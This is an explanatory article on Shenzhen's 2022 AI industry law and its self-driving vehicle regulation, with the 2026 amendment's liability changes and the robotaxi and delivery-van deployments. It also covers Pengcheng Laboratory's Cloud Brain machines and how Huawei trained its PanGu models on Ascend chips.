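# Artificial intelligence in Shenzhen: the city's laws, Pengcheng Laboratory and its technology companies

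## Shenzhen's lawmaking powers and its 2022 AI law

Shenzhen is a city in Guangdong province, on China's southern coast next to Hong Kong. The central government made it a special economic zone in 1980, which let officials try out economic rules that did not apply elsewhere in China. Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment and chips, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, have their headquarters in the city. Many makers of robots and drones work there too, and Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute, runs AI supercomputers there. In the summer of 2022 the city's legislature passed two laws within weeks of each other, one on self-driving vehicles and one on the artificial intelligence industry (the AI law). The AI law was the first law devoted to AI that any Chinese legislature had passed.

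### The power to depart from national law

Both are special economic zone regulations, local laws that Shenzhen's legislature passes under a power the national legislature granted in 1992. Inside the zone, they may depart from some national rules, but they must follow the constitution and the basic principles of national laws and administrative regulations. In the Chinese original of the AI law, 深圳市人大常委会's *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), Article 1 accordingly bases the law on the "basic principles" of the relevant national laws. The English translation omits those two words, which obscures the law's special status. Shanghai's ordinary local law on the same subject, 上海市人大常委会's *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022), passed a few weeks later, is based on the national laws themselves.

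Shenzhen also holds two national pilot zone designations, which central ministries give cities to try out AI policy or AI applications. Since 2019 it has had both the science ministry's zone for AI innovation and development and the industry ministry's zone for AI applications. A city action plan, reproduced by the trade site laoyaoba (2025), lists building both zones among the city's aims. Neither designation carries any power to make law, but they do influence where ministries begin their experiments. When the industry ministry started a trial of AI ethics reviews in May 2026, it chose the provinces and province-level cities that contain one of its zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), and Guangdong qualifies through Shenzhen.

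The push to legislate came from Beijing. In October 2020 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a reform plan for Shenzhen for 2020 to 2025. They told the city to take the lead in exploring emerging fields, among them AI, self-driving vehicles, big data and biotechnology. In the explanation accompanying the *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), legislators in the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress cite this plan as a reason for the law. They add that China had no national law on the AI industry and that a zone regulation could test one.

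### Promotion: data, scenarios and trials

DataGuidance's *Shenzhen* (2021) records the city's announcement on 29 June 2021 that the draft AI law had gone to the legislature. The public could comment from 14 to 30 July. The legislature passed the final text on 30 August 2022, and it took effect on 1 November. The law has 73 articles in seven chapters. Four chapters, with 50 articles in total, cover research, infrastructure, applications and support for companies, while the chapter on governance has ten. Much of the text lists things that the city "shall encourage" or "shall support", and such provisions are hard to breach or enforce.

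Article 2 defines AI as the use of computers, or equipment they control, to simulate, extend or expand human intelligence by sensing the environment, acquiring knowledge, making deductions and performing "other operations". The definition is very broad. It doesn't require a system to learn from data, so a program that follows hand-written rules could qualify. The 2021 draft instead defined AI as an ability to develop theories, methods, technologies and applications, according to China Justice Observer's *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Shanghai kept a definition close to that older wording, which also mentions using knowledge to obtain the best result. Shenzhen's legislators wanted a technical definition, partly because the city had no agreed way to count its AI companies or their output. Article 9 therefore requires the city to draw up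 statistical categories for the industry.

Articles 29 to 33 of the law require the city to assemble public data for AI developers and open it through a public platform. They also require anyone who passes on personal data to first remove information that identifies people. These provisions build on the city's general data regulations, in force since January 2022, which Guo, in *China’s hi-tech hub Shenzhen looks at legislation for digital economy*, described as the first by a local government in China. Those regulations limit how app developers may use personal data and forbid them to refuse service to people who withhold consent. Companies can buy and sell data through the Shenzhen Data Exchange, but no current trading figure for it was found. Nationally, the value of trade in companies' data products and services rose 39.8% in 2025, according to 央视新闻's state television report *2025年我国企业数据产品和服务交易额同比增长39.8%*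 (2026), but this does not show Shenzhen's share. Companies seem hesitant to trade data. The city's market regulator, 深圳市市场监管局, said one aim of a new standard for checking the legality of data deals was to give companies the confidence to enter the market. One district, Longgang, refunds AI companies 20% of the cost of training data bought through a data trading platform, up to 1 million yuan a year, under 深圳市龙岗区政府's *关于支持人工智能产业引领高质量发展实施细则*.

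Article 34 also encourages research bodies and companies to open up computing resources, and names Cloud Brain, Pengcheng Laboratory's series of AI supercomputers, as one platform to use.

The law's most concrete tool for creating demand is the application scenario, a specific task or place that a government opens to AI suppliers for trial or purchase. Article 43 requires the city's industry bureau to regularly publish a list of scenarios and invite solutions from suppliers in China and abroad. The city has published detailed lists. The fourth in one series, 深圳市政府's *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）*, contains 50 scenarios in government work alone. Its first entry is an assistant for people applying for public services, which should answer accurately more than 90% of the time and recognise at least 95% of users' needs. Another list, 深圳市政府's *政务领域人工智能应用场景清单*, includes an online adviser for the roughly 500,000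 people who are parties to labour disputes or represent them. However, Article 43 does not oblige an office to buy what it has advertised for, and although Article 38 requires public bodies to take the lead in using AI, it sets no target or date.

Article 44 allows a low-risk AI product that has no national or local standard yet to go on trial in Shenzhen if it meets advanced international standards or specifications. The trial may be a test, an experiment or a pilot project. The article excludes areas that involve national security, the public interest or people's personal safety. The legislators presented this as an innovation in how products reach the market, and it is probably the article that comes closest to using the zone's special power. Its weak point is the word "low-risk", because it does not identify the office that decides whether a product qualifies. It also sets no limit on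 how long a trial may last.

### Governance: an ethics committee and graded supervision

Article 65 orders the city government to set up an AI ethics committee. Its tasks are to research ethical and security norms and build a system for managing them; to analyse how data and algorithms affect information rights, social ethics and employment; to publish guidelines, white papers and examples of good company practice; and to assess and supervise how companies in the city follow the norms. The industry bureau handles the committee's daily work, which is open to criticism because the bureau is also responsible for growing the industry. The article does not specify who should sit on the committee, and it gives the committee no power to fine a company or stop a product.

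Graded supervision is oversight whose strictness depends on the risk of an AI application. Under Article 66, high-risk applications require prior assessment and risk warnings, while low-risk and moderate-risk applications require prior disclosure and later tracking. The city government must write the detailed grading measures separately.

Article 71 covers algorithms used in public decisions and in commercial fields that involve the public interest. Providers of these products or services must explain the algorithm in a way the public can easily understand. They owe this duty to the public at large, and the article as worded does not give a person the algorithm has turned down a right to know why.

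Article 72 requires developers and users of AI to review their work against ethical and security norms and to assess its possible harms. They may not offer products that endanger national security, the public interest or people's physical or mental health, or violate privacy. They also may not discriminate by race, gender, nationality, ethnicity or religious belief. The article bans price discrimination and consumer fraud that exploit data an algorithm has gathered about a customer's habits or ability to pay. It also bans the unlawful use of deep synthesis, the technology behind fabricated images, voices and video, and other violations of laws and ethical norms.

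The AI law relies on penalties in the Civil Code and the national laws on security, personal information and consumer rights. A prohibited act therefore carries a penalty only if one of those laws already punishes it, in which case the AI law adds little. The referral to those laws covers only the list of forbidden acts, so a company that breaks Article 71 by explaining its algorithm badly faces no stated penalty.

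### A triage tool and a shop chatbot

Suppose a hospital in Shenzhen wants a tool that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and recommends who should see a doctor first, while a shop wants a chatbot to answer questions on its website. Both tools are AI under Article 2. Both could also run on the same large model, which is a neural network with billions of adjustable values (parameters) trained on large amounts of text or other data. The grade therefore has to depend on what the tool is used for.

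Article 66 lists risk level, application scenario and scope of influence as the relevant conditions. The triage tool looks high-risk under these conditions, because a wrong ranking could delay treatment for someone having a heart attack. It would then need an assessment before use. Article 72 has developers assess their own products, and Article 36 has the city promote testing platforms that offer risk assessment as a service. The assessor could therefore be the company, an outside tester or a city office, and the law does not indicate what standard the tool must meet to pass. The hospital could also argue that the tool belongs in the moderate grade because a nurse checks every recommendation, so the tool only advises. Article 46 would support that argument, since it encourages hospitals to use AI as an aid to decisions, but the law does not settle which grade applies.

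The chatbot seems an easier case because it is presumably low-risk. The shop would disclose something beforehand and the authorities would track the chatbot afterwards, although the law doesn't specify what the shop discloses or to whom. If the shop is a pharmacy and customers start asking about doses, it is unclear whether the grade changes when the same software is used in a different scenario. Whatever the grade, Article 72 forbids the chatbot from quoting higher prices to customers who seem able to pay more.

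The law's grading system is circular because "risk level" is both a condition for choosing a grade and what the grade is supposed to express. The law has no list of high-risk uses and no test for recognising them, so a company cannot work out from it what its obligations are or whether it may use the trials under Article 44. Both depend on the separate grading measures.

### What the city carried out

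Four years after the law took effect, no evidence of those measures or of the ethics committee has come to light. In November 2024 the city government issued a plan on ethics in science and technology, 深圳市政府办公厅's *深圳市关于加强科技伦理治理的实施方案* (2024). It sets up a coordinating body with its office in the science and technology innovation bureau, advised by a committee of experts, and requires institutions that do sensitive AI research to have their own ethics committees. The industry bureau leads on matters that concern the AI industry. The municipal committee of Article 65 does not appear in the plan. On grading, departments are to "explore" a risk-based system of review and supervision, although the AI law had made one mandatory two years earlier.

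None of the nine government rules due in Shenzhen in 2026 concerns the grading of AI either. *深圳发布2026年度立法工作计划及重大行政决策事项目录* (樊, 2026) lists them by name, and one concerns the opening of public data, which the AI law also covers. Another 18 rules are in reserve, but that account does not give their titles. This does not prove that nothing exists, because the city could issue grading measures as a lower-ranking document outside its legislative programme, and a committee could meet without announcing it. Still, supervision that companies are supposed to follow would have to be public to be of much use. The available evidence suggests that Shenzhen has adopted graded supervision in principle but has no procedure for it yet.

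Scenarios have fared better, though the city's legislature has a reservation about them. It has inspected how the city carries out the law, and an official of its planning and budget committee described the findings in *AI立法地方探路* (2026), a report in 瞭望, a weekly magazine of the Xinhua news agency. The official saw clear results from AI in government services, city management and the courts. But the inspectors also found that, to some extent, publishing scenarios received more attention than putting them to use. They recommended improvements, which the city took up in its later AI policies. The account has little detail and gives no count of how many published scenarios led to a working system. It also comes from a body describing its own influence, so the criticism is more credible than the praise, because the official had little to gain from volunteering it.

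The legislature has since revised its regulation on small and medium-sized businesses, with effect from 1 November 2026. According to 王 (2026), in *力挺人工智能“一人公司”社区发展！深圳修法护航中小企业*, the regulation requires the industry bureau to give such firms priority, other things being equal, when it offers chances to test AI in scenarios or demonstrate it. This may change which firms get these chances, but it does not oblige the host of a trial to become a customer.

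### Shanghai and the claim to be first

Shenzhen's legislators called their law China's first special legislation for the AI industry, and South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China’s artificial intelligence hub* likewise described it as the country's first local regulation dedicated to AI development. It was the first to be adopted, 23 days before Shanghai passed its own law on 22 September 2022. But Shanghai's law took effect on 1 October and Shenzhen's on 1 November, so for a month Shanghai's was the only AI industry law in force in China. Xinhua's *Shanghai municipal legislature rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022) correctly called Shanghai's law the first at provincial level, since Shanghai ranks as a province and Shenzhen does not.

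The similarities between the two cities' laws matter more than which came first. Shanghai also chose graded management and an expert committee on AI ethics. Its provision for "sandbox" supervision, meaning trials of new technology under relaxed rules, is similar to Shenzhen's Article 44. The two cities were preparing their drafts at the same time and under the same national policies, so it would be hard to show that either copied the other.

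### The drafts of 2026

Local lawmaking on AI was fairly quiet after 2022 but picked up sharply in 2026. Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen gave AI bills a first reading. Guangdong province and Hangzhou put drafts out for comment between July and September, and Guangzhou was preparing for a third reading. The magazine 瞭望 reports that this round keeps the model of the Shenzhen and Shanghai laws, with prior assessment for high-risk uses and lighter treatment for the rest. The new drafts go further in basing grades on the application's risk. Hangzhou's would set the grade by the scenario, the system's level of intelligence and a prior risk assessment, and adjust it over time. But a Hangzhou official told the magazine that the draft leaves room to refine the list of risks and the standards, which Shenzhen's 2022 law also left more or less unsettled.

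The new duties respond to technology that Shenzhen's legislators had barely encountered. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told 瞭望 that large models had not reached the public in 2022 and that the laws of that year were meant to help the industry get started. The drafts of Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou would make providers of generative AI responsible for preventing illegal content, with content review and emergency procedures. Jiangsu's draft would also let people demand an intelligible explanation when an algorithm's decision may affect their rights in fields such as health care, finance or the courts, an individual right missing from Shenzhen's Article 71. Shenzhen's law orders research into AI's effects on employment, while Hangzhou's draft would have officials guard against employers using AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs.

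*广州拟为人工智能立法* (曹, 郭 and 穗, 2026) reports that Guangzhou's draft would forbid anyone to run self-driving or medical assistance systems without an effective mechanism for safety intervention. A hospital there would know that it had to provide at least this mechanism for the triage tool, whatever grade the tool received. Guangzhou would also publish its scenarios once a year with conditions of use, a responsible office and a time limit for each, which is more than Article 43 requires of Shenzhen.

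Other cities have had the same difficulty with scenarios. Officials in Nanjing said they drafted their 62-article regulation partly because scenarios were not being developed and used enough, according to *《南京市人工智能产业发展和创新应用促进条例（草案）》进入审议* (紫牛新闻, 2026). Xiamen, also a special economic zone, has an AI industry worth more than 55 billion yuan but has trouble matching suppliers with users (蔡, 2026, *厦门人工智能产业促进条例草案提交一审*). To address this, the industry department would post specialists called "AI commissioners" to government offices and industrial parks to plan scenarios and give technical advice. Xiamen's bill reached its second reading on 21 October (沈, 2026, *厦门市人大常委会审议四部法规草案*).

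It is hard to say how much of this is due to Shenzhen's influence. Grading by risk is common in AI policy well beyond China, and the drafters could also draw on several years of national rules on algorithms and generative AI. Guangdong's draft will matter most to Shenzhen because, if the province passes it, it will apply in the city except where Shenzhen uses its zone powers to depart from it.

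## The self-driving vehicle regulation and its 2026 amendment

Shenzhen has used its zone powers more boldly for self-driving vehicles than for AI in general. *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*, by Yu, Zhu and Zheng, explains that national authorities normally decide which car models may go on sale in China, and that most local legislatures have little room to act. Shenzhen's legislature passed its vehicle regulation on 23 June 2022, and it took effect on 1 August. The regulation lets the city approve models itself and determines who pays after a crash. China had no national law on driverless cars at the time.

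The regulation covers "intelligent connected vehicles", meaning cars in which an automated system can replace the human driver. Article 3 of the 2022 text, in the official English translation, 深圳市司法局's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on the Administration of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2024), sorts them into three grades:

- Conditional automation: the system drives under the conditions it was designed for, and a driver must take over at once when it asks.
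- High automation: the system performs all driving tasks under those conditions, but in a specific environment it may still ask a driver to take over.
- Full automation: the system can drive on every kind of road that a human driver can, without any manual operation.

These grades have the same names as Levels 3, 4 and 5 of the national scale, which runs from 0 to 5. For example, a Level 4 car might drive itself anywhere in one mapped district but not in the next city.

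### From the catalogue to the road

A manufacturer can sell a self-driving car in Shenzhen only if the model is in the national product catalogue or the city's own. To get a model into the city catalogue, the manufacturer sends documents to the industry bureau for review and then submits the car to a testing body the bureau recognises. The bureau lists models that meet Shenzhen's local standards and may restrict where and for what purpose people use them. Anyone who sells an unlisted model loses the cars and pays a fine of three to five times their value.

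The owner must then register the car with the traffic police. Article 28 requires the car to send safety data to a government monitoring platform and the owner to hold both compulsory traffic insurance and third-party liability insurance. A car that carries people also needs insurance for its passengers. This is useful because China's compulsory insurance typically excludes people inside the insured vehicle, as Yu and colleagues point out. A company that wants to charge for rides needs a transport business permit, and each of its cars needs a transport certificate (Article 39).

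Companies can also put vehicles on the road without a catalogue listing by applying for road tests or for "demonstration applications", which are trial runs with passengers or goods. These vehicles carry temporary number plates and stay on roads the city has chosen. In practice this has been the main route. Shenzhen was still exploring how to set up its catalogue when Yu and colleagues wrote, and no evidence has emerged that any model has been listed in it.

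### Who pays after a crash

Under Article 53 of the 2022 text, if the self-driving car's side is responsible for the damage, the driver compensates the victim. If the car is fully automated and has no driver, the owner and manager do. The manager could be a taxi company that runs the car for someone else. Under Article 54, whoever paid may then claim the money from the manufacturer or seller if a defect in the car caused the harm.

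That second claim depends on evidence, so Article 37 requires the car to record at least the 90 seconds before an accident or failure. The record includes the car's position, its operating status, whether the system or a person was driving, and video from inside and outside. The car must keep this data for at least 30 days.

Suppose a self-driving car turns left and hits a cyclist, causing 300,000 yuan in damage, and the car's side is wholly responsible. If there is a driver, the driver owes the cyclist 300,000 yuan, and the insurers pay up to their policy limits. If the recording shows that the system failed to detect the cyclist and gave no warning, the driver has a case for recovering the money from the manufacturer. But if the system asked the driver to take over in good time and the driver did nothing, there may be no defect, in which case the driver and the insurers bear the loss.

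If the car is fully automated and empty, its owner and manager owe the same 300,000 yuan, but the regulation doesn't set each one's share. The cyclist doesn't have to prove anything about the software in either case. If a robotaxi company owns its cars and develops their driving system, its later claim against the manufacturer could partly be a claim against itself. A private owner would have to bring a claim against a carmaker, and 30 days is a short time to secure the evidence.

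### Robotaxis in the wrong grade

Article 34 of the 2022 text required conditionally and highly automated cars (Levels 3 and 4) to have a driver. Fully automated cars could operate without one, but only in areas that the traffic police had designated. Tang (2022), in *Shenzhen Lays Out China's First Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, reported that Level 3 and 4 cars needed a safety officer on board, who would bear full responsibility for an accident.

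This fits badly with how robotaxis work. They drive themselves without help, but only within an approved service area, which makes them Level 4. Under the 2022 text, only fully automated cars in the strict sense could go driverless, which excluded the Level 4 cars that companies were building. Fully automated cars had not entered testing in China when Yu and colleagues wrote.

Trials offered a way round this, but Shenzhen was slow there too. Greg (2025), in *Shenzhen unveils new regulations to support fully driverless vehicle testing*, reports that in October 2025 the transport bureau published draft test rules that supported fully driverless testing. This was three years after Shenzhen passed the country's first local law on self-driving vehicles. The bureau's explanation of the draft, 深圳市交通运输局's *深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）编制说明*, names Beijing, Guangzhou and Wuhan as the cities where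 the move to cars with nobody inside was most evident, and proposes borrowing from the mature practice of other cities.

### What the amendment changed

The legislature adopted the amendment on 25 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The city gazette published the decision, 深圳市人大常委会's *关于修改〈深圳经济特区智能网联汽车管理条例〉的决定* (2026), with the full new text of the regulation.

Article 3 no longer defines the three grades of automation (conditional, high and full) and leaves that to national standards. The new Article 34 lets highly automated cars run without a driver, but they must have manual controls, except for special types or uses. Fully automated cars need neither controls nor a driver. Any car without a driver must stay in the areas and on the roads that the traffic police designate. Under Article 35, only the driver of a conditionally automated car has to sit at the wheel and watch the road.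 Cars of the two higher grades must deal with trouble on their own, for example by switching on the hazard lights and parking out of the way.

Articles 51 and 53 now allocate fines and compensation by the car's grade and by whether the system is switched on. Under the old text, these depended only on whether there was a driver. The table shows who compensates the victim when the self-driving car's side is responsible.

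| Situation | 2022 text | Since 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person is driving | Driver | Driver |
| Conditional automation, system on | Driver | Driver |
| High automation, system on, person at the wheel | Driver | Owner and manager |
| High automation, system on, no driver | No rule, since a driver was compulsory | Owner and manager |
| Full automation, system on, person at the wheel | Driver | Owner and manager |
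| Full automation, system on, no driver | Owner and manager | Owner and manager |

In the example of the cyclist, before July 2026 the person at the wheel of a highly automated car would have owed the 300,000 yuan. Now the car's owner and manager owe it if the system was driving. The change matters most to employees, such as a safety officer in a company's robotaxi, and makes no difference to someone who owns the car they are sitting in.

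The amendment changes the permit rules less, keeping the catalogue, registration and the transport permit for paid rides. A new Article 14 supports testing cars of the same model, architecture and system in batches, which should spare companies some repetition. Article 17 already let the city explore commercial pilots and open whole districts to trials if their roadside equipment was relatively good. The amendment drops the equipment condition and lets the city explore opening its entire territory to trials, under detailed rules that the city government must write separately. Article 31 now requires manufacturers and sellers to advertise a car's functions truthfully.

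Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) treated the admission of Level 4 cars as the main change. Posts on Chinese social media went further, claiming that driverless taxis would operate across the whole city from 1 July. The national rumour-checking service 中国互联网联合辟谣平台 rejected this claim in *深圳将全域开放无人驾驶？官方回应* (2026). An official of Shenzhen's industry association for connected vehicles told the service that driverless vehicles were still limited to tests and demonstrations, and that the city government had issued no policy on commercial pilots.

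The amendment closes the gap in Article 34 but leaves another. Under Article 50, the chapter on fines and compensation applies only to "lawfully registered" vehicles. Robotaxis on trial have temporary plates, so on a literal reading the new liability rules do not cover them. Under Article 19, the national testing rules apply to matters the regulation does not cover. On that reading, the clearer liability rules would apply mainly to cars that have not yet been listed in the catalogue and registered.

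### Paying first and proving a defect later

Critics of the owner-pays rule object that it puts the burden on the wrong party, because the driver or owner has to pay first and then prove a defect in software that only the manufacturer understands well. Article 49 of Shenzhen's regulation lets companies obtain anonymised accident data about their own products with the consent of the police, but no article gives a private owner a right to the car's records. Experts quoted in 澎湃新闻's *道交法修订设“自动驾驶”专章，激活状态违法车企担责* (2026) also warn that a system may hand control back in the final second before a crash, which makes it hard to settle who was driving. The 90 seconds of data should help with that if they are saved.

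The usual reply is that victims get their money sooner because they only have to find the car's owner, who must carry insurance, and don't have to wait while engineers argue about an algorithm. This is a good reason for having one obvious payer, but it does not show that the payer should be the owner. A manufacturer is just as easy to find and usually has more money, as supporters of manufacturer liability argue. Yu and colleagues favour the owner and manager because traffic law already uses both terms and they can fit different business models. Baidu and Huawei, which both develop driving systems, helped fund their research.

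The objection is strongest for conditionally automated cars, whose drivers must watch the road the whole time and still pay if the system makes a mistake. This removes much of the reason to buy such a car. The objection is weakest for robotaxis, whose owners are normally companies with their own lawyers and data.

A draft revision of the national Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to the legislature on 25 August 2026, would hold manufacturers and importers answerable for traffic violations committed while the system is driving. A company that claims something else was to blame would have to prove it. Shenzhen's Article 51 punishes the driver or the owner and manager for the same violations, so if the revision passes, the city would have to change its rule or defend it as a special economic zone exception. The reported provision does not settle who compensates victims.

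The city's power to approve vehicle models may also matter less from 1 July 2027, when a mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles takes effect. The standard requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, according to 央视财经's *智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统安全国标发布！核心要点梳理* (2026). Manufacturers will probably prefer a national listing, because a place in Shenzhen's catalogue gives them access only to the Shenzhen market.

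### Vehicles on the road

The city's plan for 2022 to 2025 set a target of more than 1,000 driverless vehicles on its roads by the end of 2025. No count for that date was found, but 钛媒体's *深圳开放无人车道路超1.26万公里，保有量运营密度居国内首位* (2026) reports 1,300 on 30 June 2026. 张's *Shenzhen : le déploiement des véhicules autonomes de livraison passe à la vitesse supérieure* (2026) reports 1,337 by the end of July, including 837 delivery vehicles.

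These are all "special-purpose" vehicles, such as delivery vans and street sweepers, not robotaxis. Yu and colleagues say it is unsettled whether such vehicles count as motor vehicles. Shenzhen therefore reached its number largely with vehicles that carry no passengers, while most of the vehicle regulation concerns cars.

The delivery vans made 3.16 million deliveries in June 2026 and served every district except Dapeng, according to industry association figures reported in *深圳无人物流车超837辆 已开放线路2713条* (肖, 2026). This saved about 3.08 million yuan, or roughly one yuan per delivery. The association also counted 837 delivery vehicles in June, so the fleet apparently did not grow in July, although the number of routes rose from 2,713 to 2,890.

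Since March 2026 the vans may also drive between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. At the end of July 172 of them did so on 437 routes, up from two routes at the start, according to 中国经济网's *“网约无人车”，来了！央视点赞深圳无人车发展* (2026). One company, Neolix, supplied 96 of them. The 172 vans together covered about 40,000 kilometres at night in a month, which is less than ten kilometres per van per night, so these are short shuttle runs. At a parcel hub in Longhua district, vans leave about every ten minutes for five nearby delivery stations (央视财经, *“网约无人车”，来了*, 2026). In Longgang district, small shops can now book a van through an app. In that scheme Neolix, the technology supplier, has accepted primary responsibility for safety, a burden that Article 53 places on owners and managers.

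Baidu's Apollo Go received permission for a commercial robotaxi pilot in Pingshan district in June 2023, and DeepRoute was running a Level 4 taxi service in Futian by March 2024, according to *SZ pioneers self-driving cars* (2024). Pony.ai, now one of the main operators, announced fully driverless service in Shenzhen in November 2025 (EconoTimes' *China Expands Driverless Robotaxis and Medical Drone Routes*). It holds permits for fully driverless commercial operation in Bao'an and Nanshan districts, according to 杨阳腾's *推进智驾汽车加速落地* (2026). These are presumably district pilots, which would explain why the industry association said a few days earlier that no city-level policy existed. Momenta, another developer, received approval for road tests in July 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026).

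Pony.ai has almost 2,000 cars, apparently across all four Chinese cities where it operates, and the number in Shenzhen is unclear. The company reports that in Shenzhen in February 2026, its newest model received up to 25 orders per car on the best day and made a monthly profit per car, although the company as a whole may not be profitable.

Three Associated Press journalists rode in one of its cars in November 2026, according to *The driverless taxis, robots and tech companies in APEC host city Shenzhen* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. The car had nobody at the wheel and took 24 minutes to cover 7.6 kilometres. The ride cost 12.7 yuan, less than an ordinary taxi because of a first-trip discount. Passengers could travel only between fixed points, and the pick-up points were all in the west of the city.

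Robotaxi services were reduced that week because of restrictions ahead of the APEC summit on 18 and 19 November. No suspension after an accident has come to light, but this is weak evidence of safety because no accident count for Shenzhen's driverless vehicles has come to light either. The city's platform receives 42 types of data from each special-purpose vehicle and flags 17 kinds of incident, including abnormal stops and departures from the route, so officials could publish a safety record alongside the monthly totals of vans and routes.

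## Pengcheng Laboratory, Huawei's chips and US export controls

Article 34 of the AI law recommends Pengcheng Laboratory's Cloud Brain machines to developers. Since 2020 these machines have run on Ascend, Huawei's family of chips for training and running AI models. The United States began restricting Huawei's access to chip technology in 2019, so what Shenzhen can offer its developers depends partly on how many chips Huawei can make and how good they are.

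### The laboratory and its machines

The governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen set up Pengcheng Laboratory in 2018, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. The laboratory works on communications, cyberspace and AI. Its founding director is Gao Wen, a computer scientist who also holds a chair at Peking University and sits in the national legislature. *Wen Gao*, Informa's speaker profile for a June 2026 conference, still lists him as director. In 2021 the laboratory had 31 members of China's national academies and more than 150 partner companies and universities, according to its recruitment notice for a joint doctoral programme.

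No current budget for the laboratory has come to light, but Cloud Brain is one of five big science projects that cost 31.8 billion yuan in all, according to 深圳市审计局's *深圳市2024年度本级预算执行和其他财政收支审计工作报告* (2025). The auditors found an inflated contract, tenders at fixed prices and one project that stood unused for 21 months after it passed its final inspection. They did not name the projects at fault, so the findings may not concern Cloud Brain.

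Speed figures for AI machines are directly comparable only if they use the same number format. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second. AI training mostly uses numbers 16 bits long (FP16 or BF16) or 8 bits long (FP8), while physics simulations usually need 64 bits. Shorter numbers are less exact, but a chip can typically process twice as many each time the length halves. LineShine, a supercomputer developed in Guangdong, led the world ranking in June 2026 with 2,198 petaflops at 64 bits, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong-developed LineShine tops latest TOP500 supercomputer ranking* (2026). The 16,000 petaflops planned for Cloud Brain III almost certainly refers to shorter numbers, so it should not be read as seven times LineShine's speed.

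| Machine | Chips | Speed | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain I (2019) | About 1,000 Nvidia V100 | About 100 petaflops | 16-bit |
| Cloud Brain II (2020) | 4,096 Ascend 910 | 1,000 petaflops | 16-bit |
| Cloud Brain III (under construction) | Ascend 910C in the 2023 plan; no count found | 10,000 petaflops in trial operation, 16,000 planned | Not stated |

Cloud Brain II began trial operation in October 2020 and also has 2,048 ordinary processors, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Pengcheng Cloud Brain II tops rankings* (2020). Its speed is a theoretical peak, which assumes every chip runs at full capacity. Gao (2020), in *The Open Source Ecosystem and Data Sharing Security System*, gives 256 teraflops (trillions of calculations per second) for one Ascend 910, so 4,096 of them would total 1,049 petaflops.

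Cloud Brain III is partly running. Gao announced in 2023 that it would use the Ascend 910C and reach up to 16,000 petaflops, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023). The first 10,000 petaflops went into trial operation in October 2026 while construction continued, according to 睿思网's *鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026). The latter source is a short item on an infrastructure and property site, and no announcement by the laboratory itself has emerged.

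*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on Huawei's own system, gives the 910C chip's speed as about 752 teraflops at 16 bits. If Cloud Brain III uses that chip and its speed is also stated at 16 bits, 10,000 petaflops would take about 13,300 chips and the full machine about 21,300. If its speed is stated at 8 bits, it would need half as many.

The machine's storage is better documented. It came first in a world ranking of storage systems in June 2026, with a score of 603,334, according to the financial news agency 财联社. Cloud Brain II led the same ranking in 2020 with 7,044. Fast storage keeps the chips supplied with data, but the score does not measure how fast they calculate.

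### Dividing a model among 2,048 chips

Huawei and the laboratory trained PanGu-α, a Chinese language model, on 2,048 Ascend 910 chips. Zeng, Ren and colleagues describe three versions in *PanGu-α* (2021). The largest has 207 billion parameters, and they believed it was the largest Chinese language model at the time.

The model was too large for one chip. At two bytes per parameter, the parameters alone take up 414 gigabytes, and an Ascend 910 has 32 gigabytes of memory. Training also needs memory for the corrections to each parameter and for intermediate results. One chip would also have been too slow. By a common estimate, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). One chip at its theoretical peak would therefore process about 206 tokens per second and need 56 days for a billion tokens. With 2,048 chips at peak, the same billion would take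 about 40 minutes.

Zeng and colleagues combined five techniques:

- Data parallelism: groups of chips hold copies of the model, and each group reads different text. The groups then average their corrections so that the copies stay identical.
- Operator-level parallelism: several chips share one multiplication. The largest matrices in PanGu-α measure 16,384 by 65,536, so each of eight chips could take 8,192 columns.
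- Pipeline parallelism: different chips hold different layers and pass their results on. The model's 64 layers could, for example, form 16 stages of four layers each.
- Optimizer parallelism: the copies share out the running statistics that training keeps for each parameter, instead of each storing a full set.
- Rematerialisation: chips discard some intermediate results and calculate them again when they need them, which costs time but saves memory.

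Each split makes chips wait for one another. Engineers usually put chips that share a multiplication close together, because these chips have to exchange results many times per layer, more often than whole copies of the model do. Huawei's MindSpore software automates much of this arrangement.

The paper is good evidence that Ascend chips could train a model of this size in 2021, but weaker evidence of the model's quality, because the paper's broad set of Chinese language tests covered only the two smaller versions, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters.

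### Pangu and CloudMatrix since 2025

Most of Huawei's newer Pangu models use a "mixture of experts". Such a model contains many small sub-networks (experts) and activates only a few for each token, which reduces computation but requires chips to exchange more data. If most tokens need experts on the same chip, the other chips sit idle. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) deals with this by sorting the experts into groups on different chips and having every token use the same number from each group. The model has 72 billion parameters and uses 16 billion per token. For training, Huawei split each multiplication over eight chips and the layers over five stages, so one copy of the shared layers occupied 40 chips. Huawei reported that the model beat Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and other open models of similar size.

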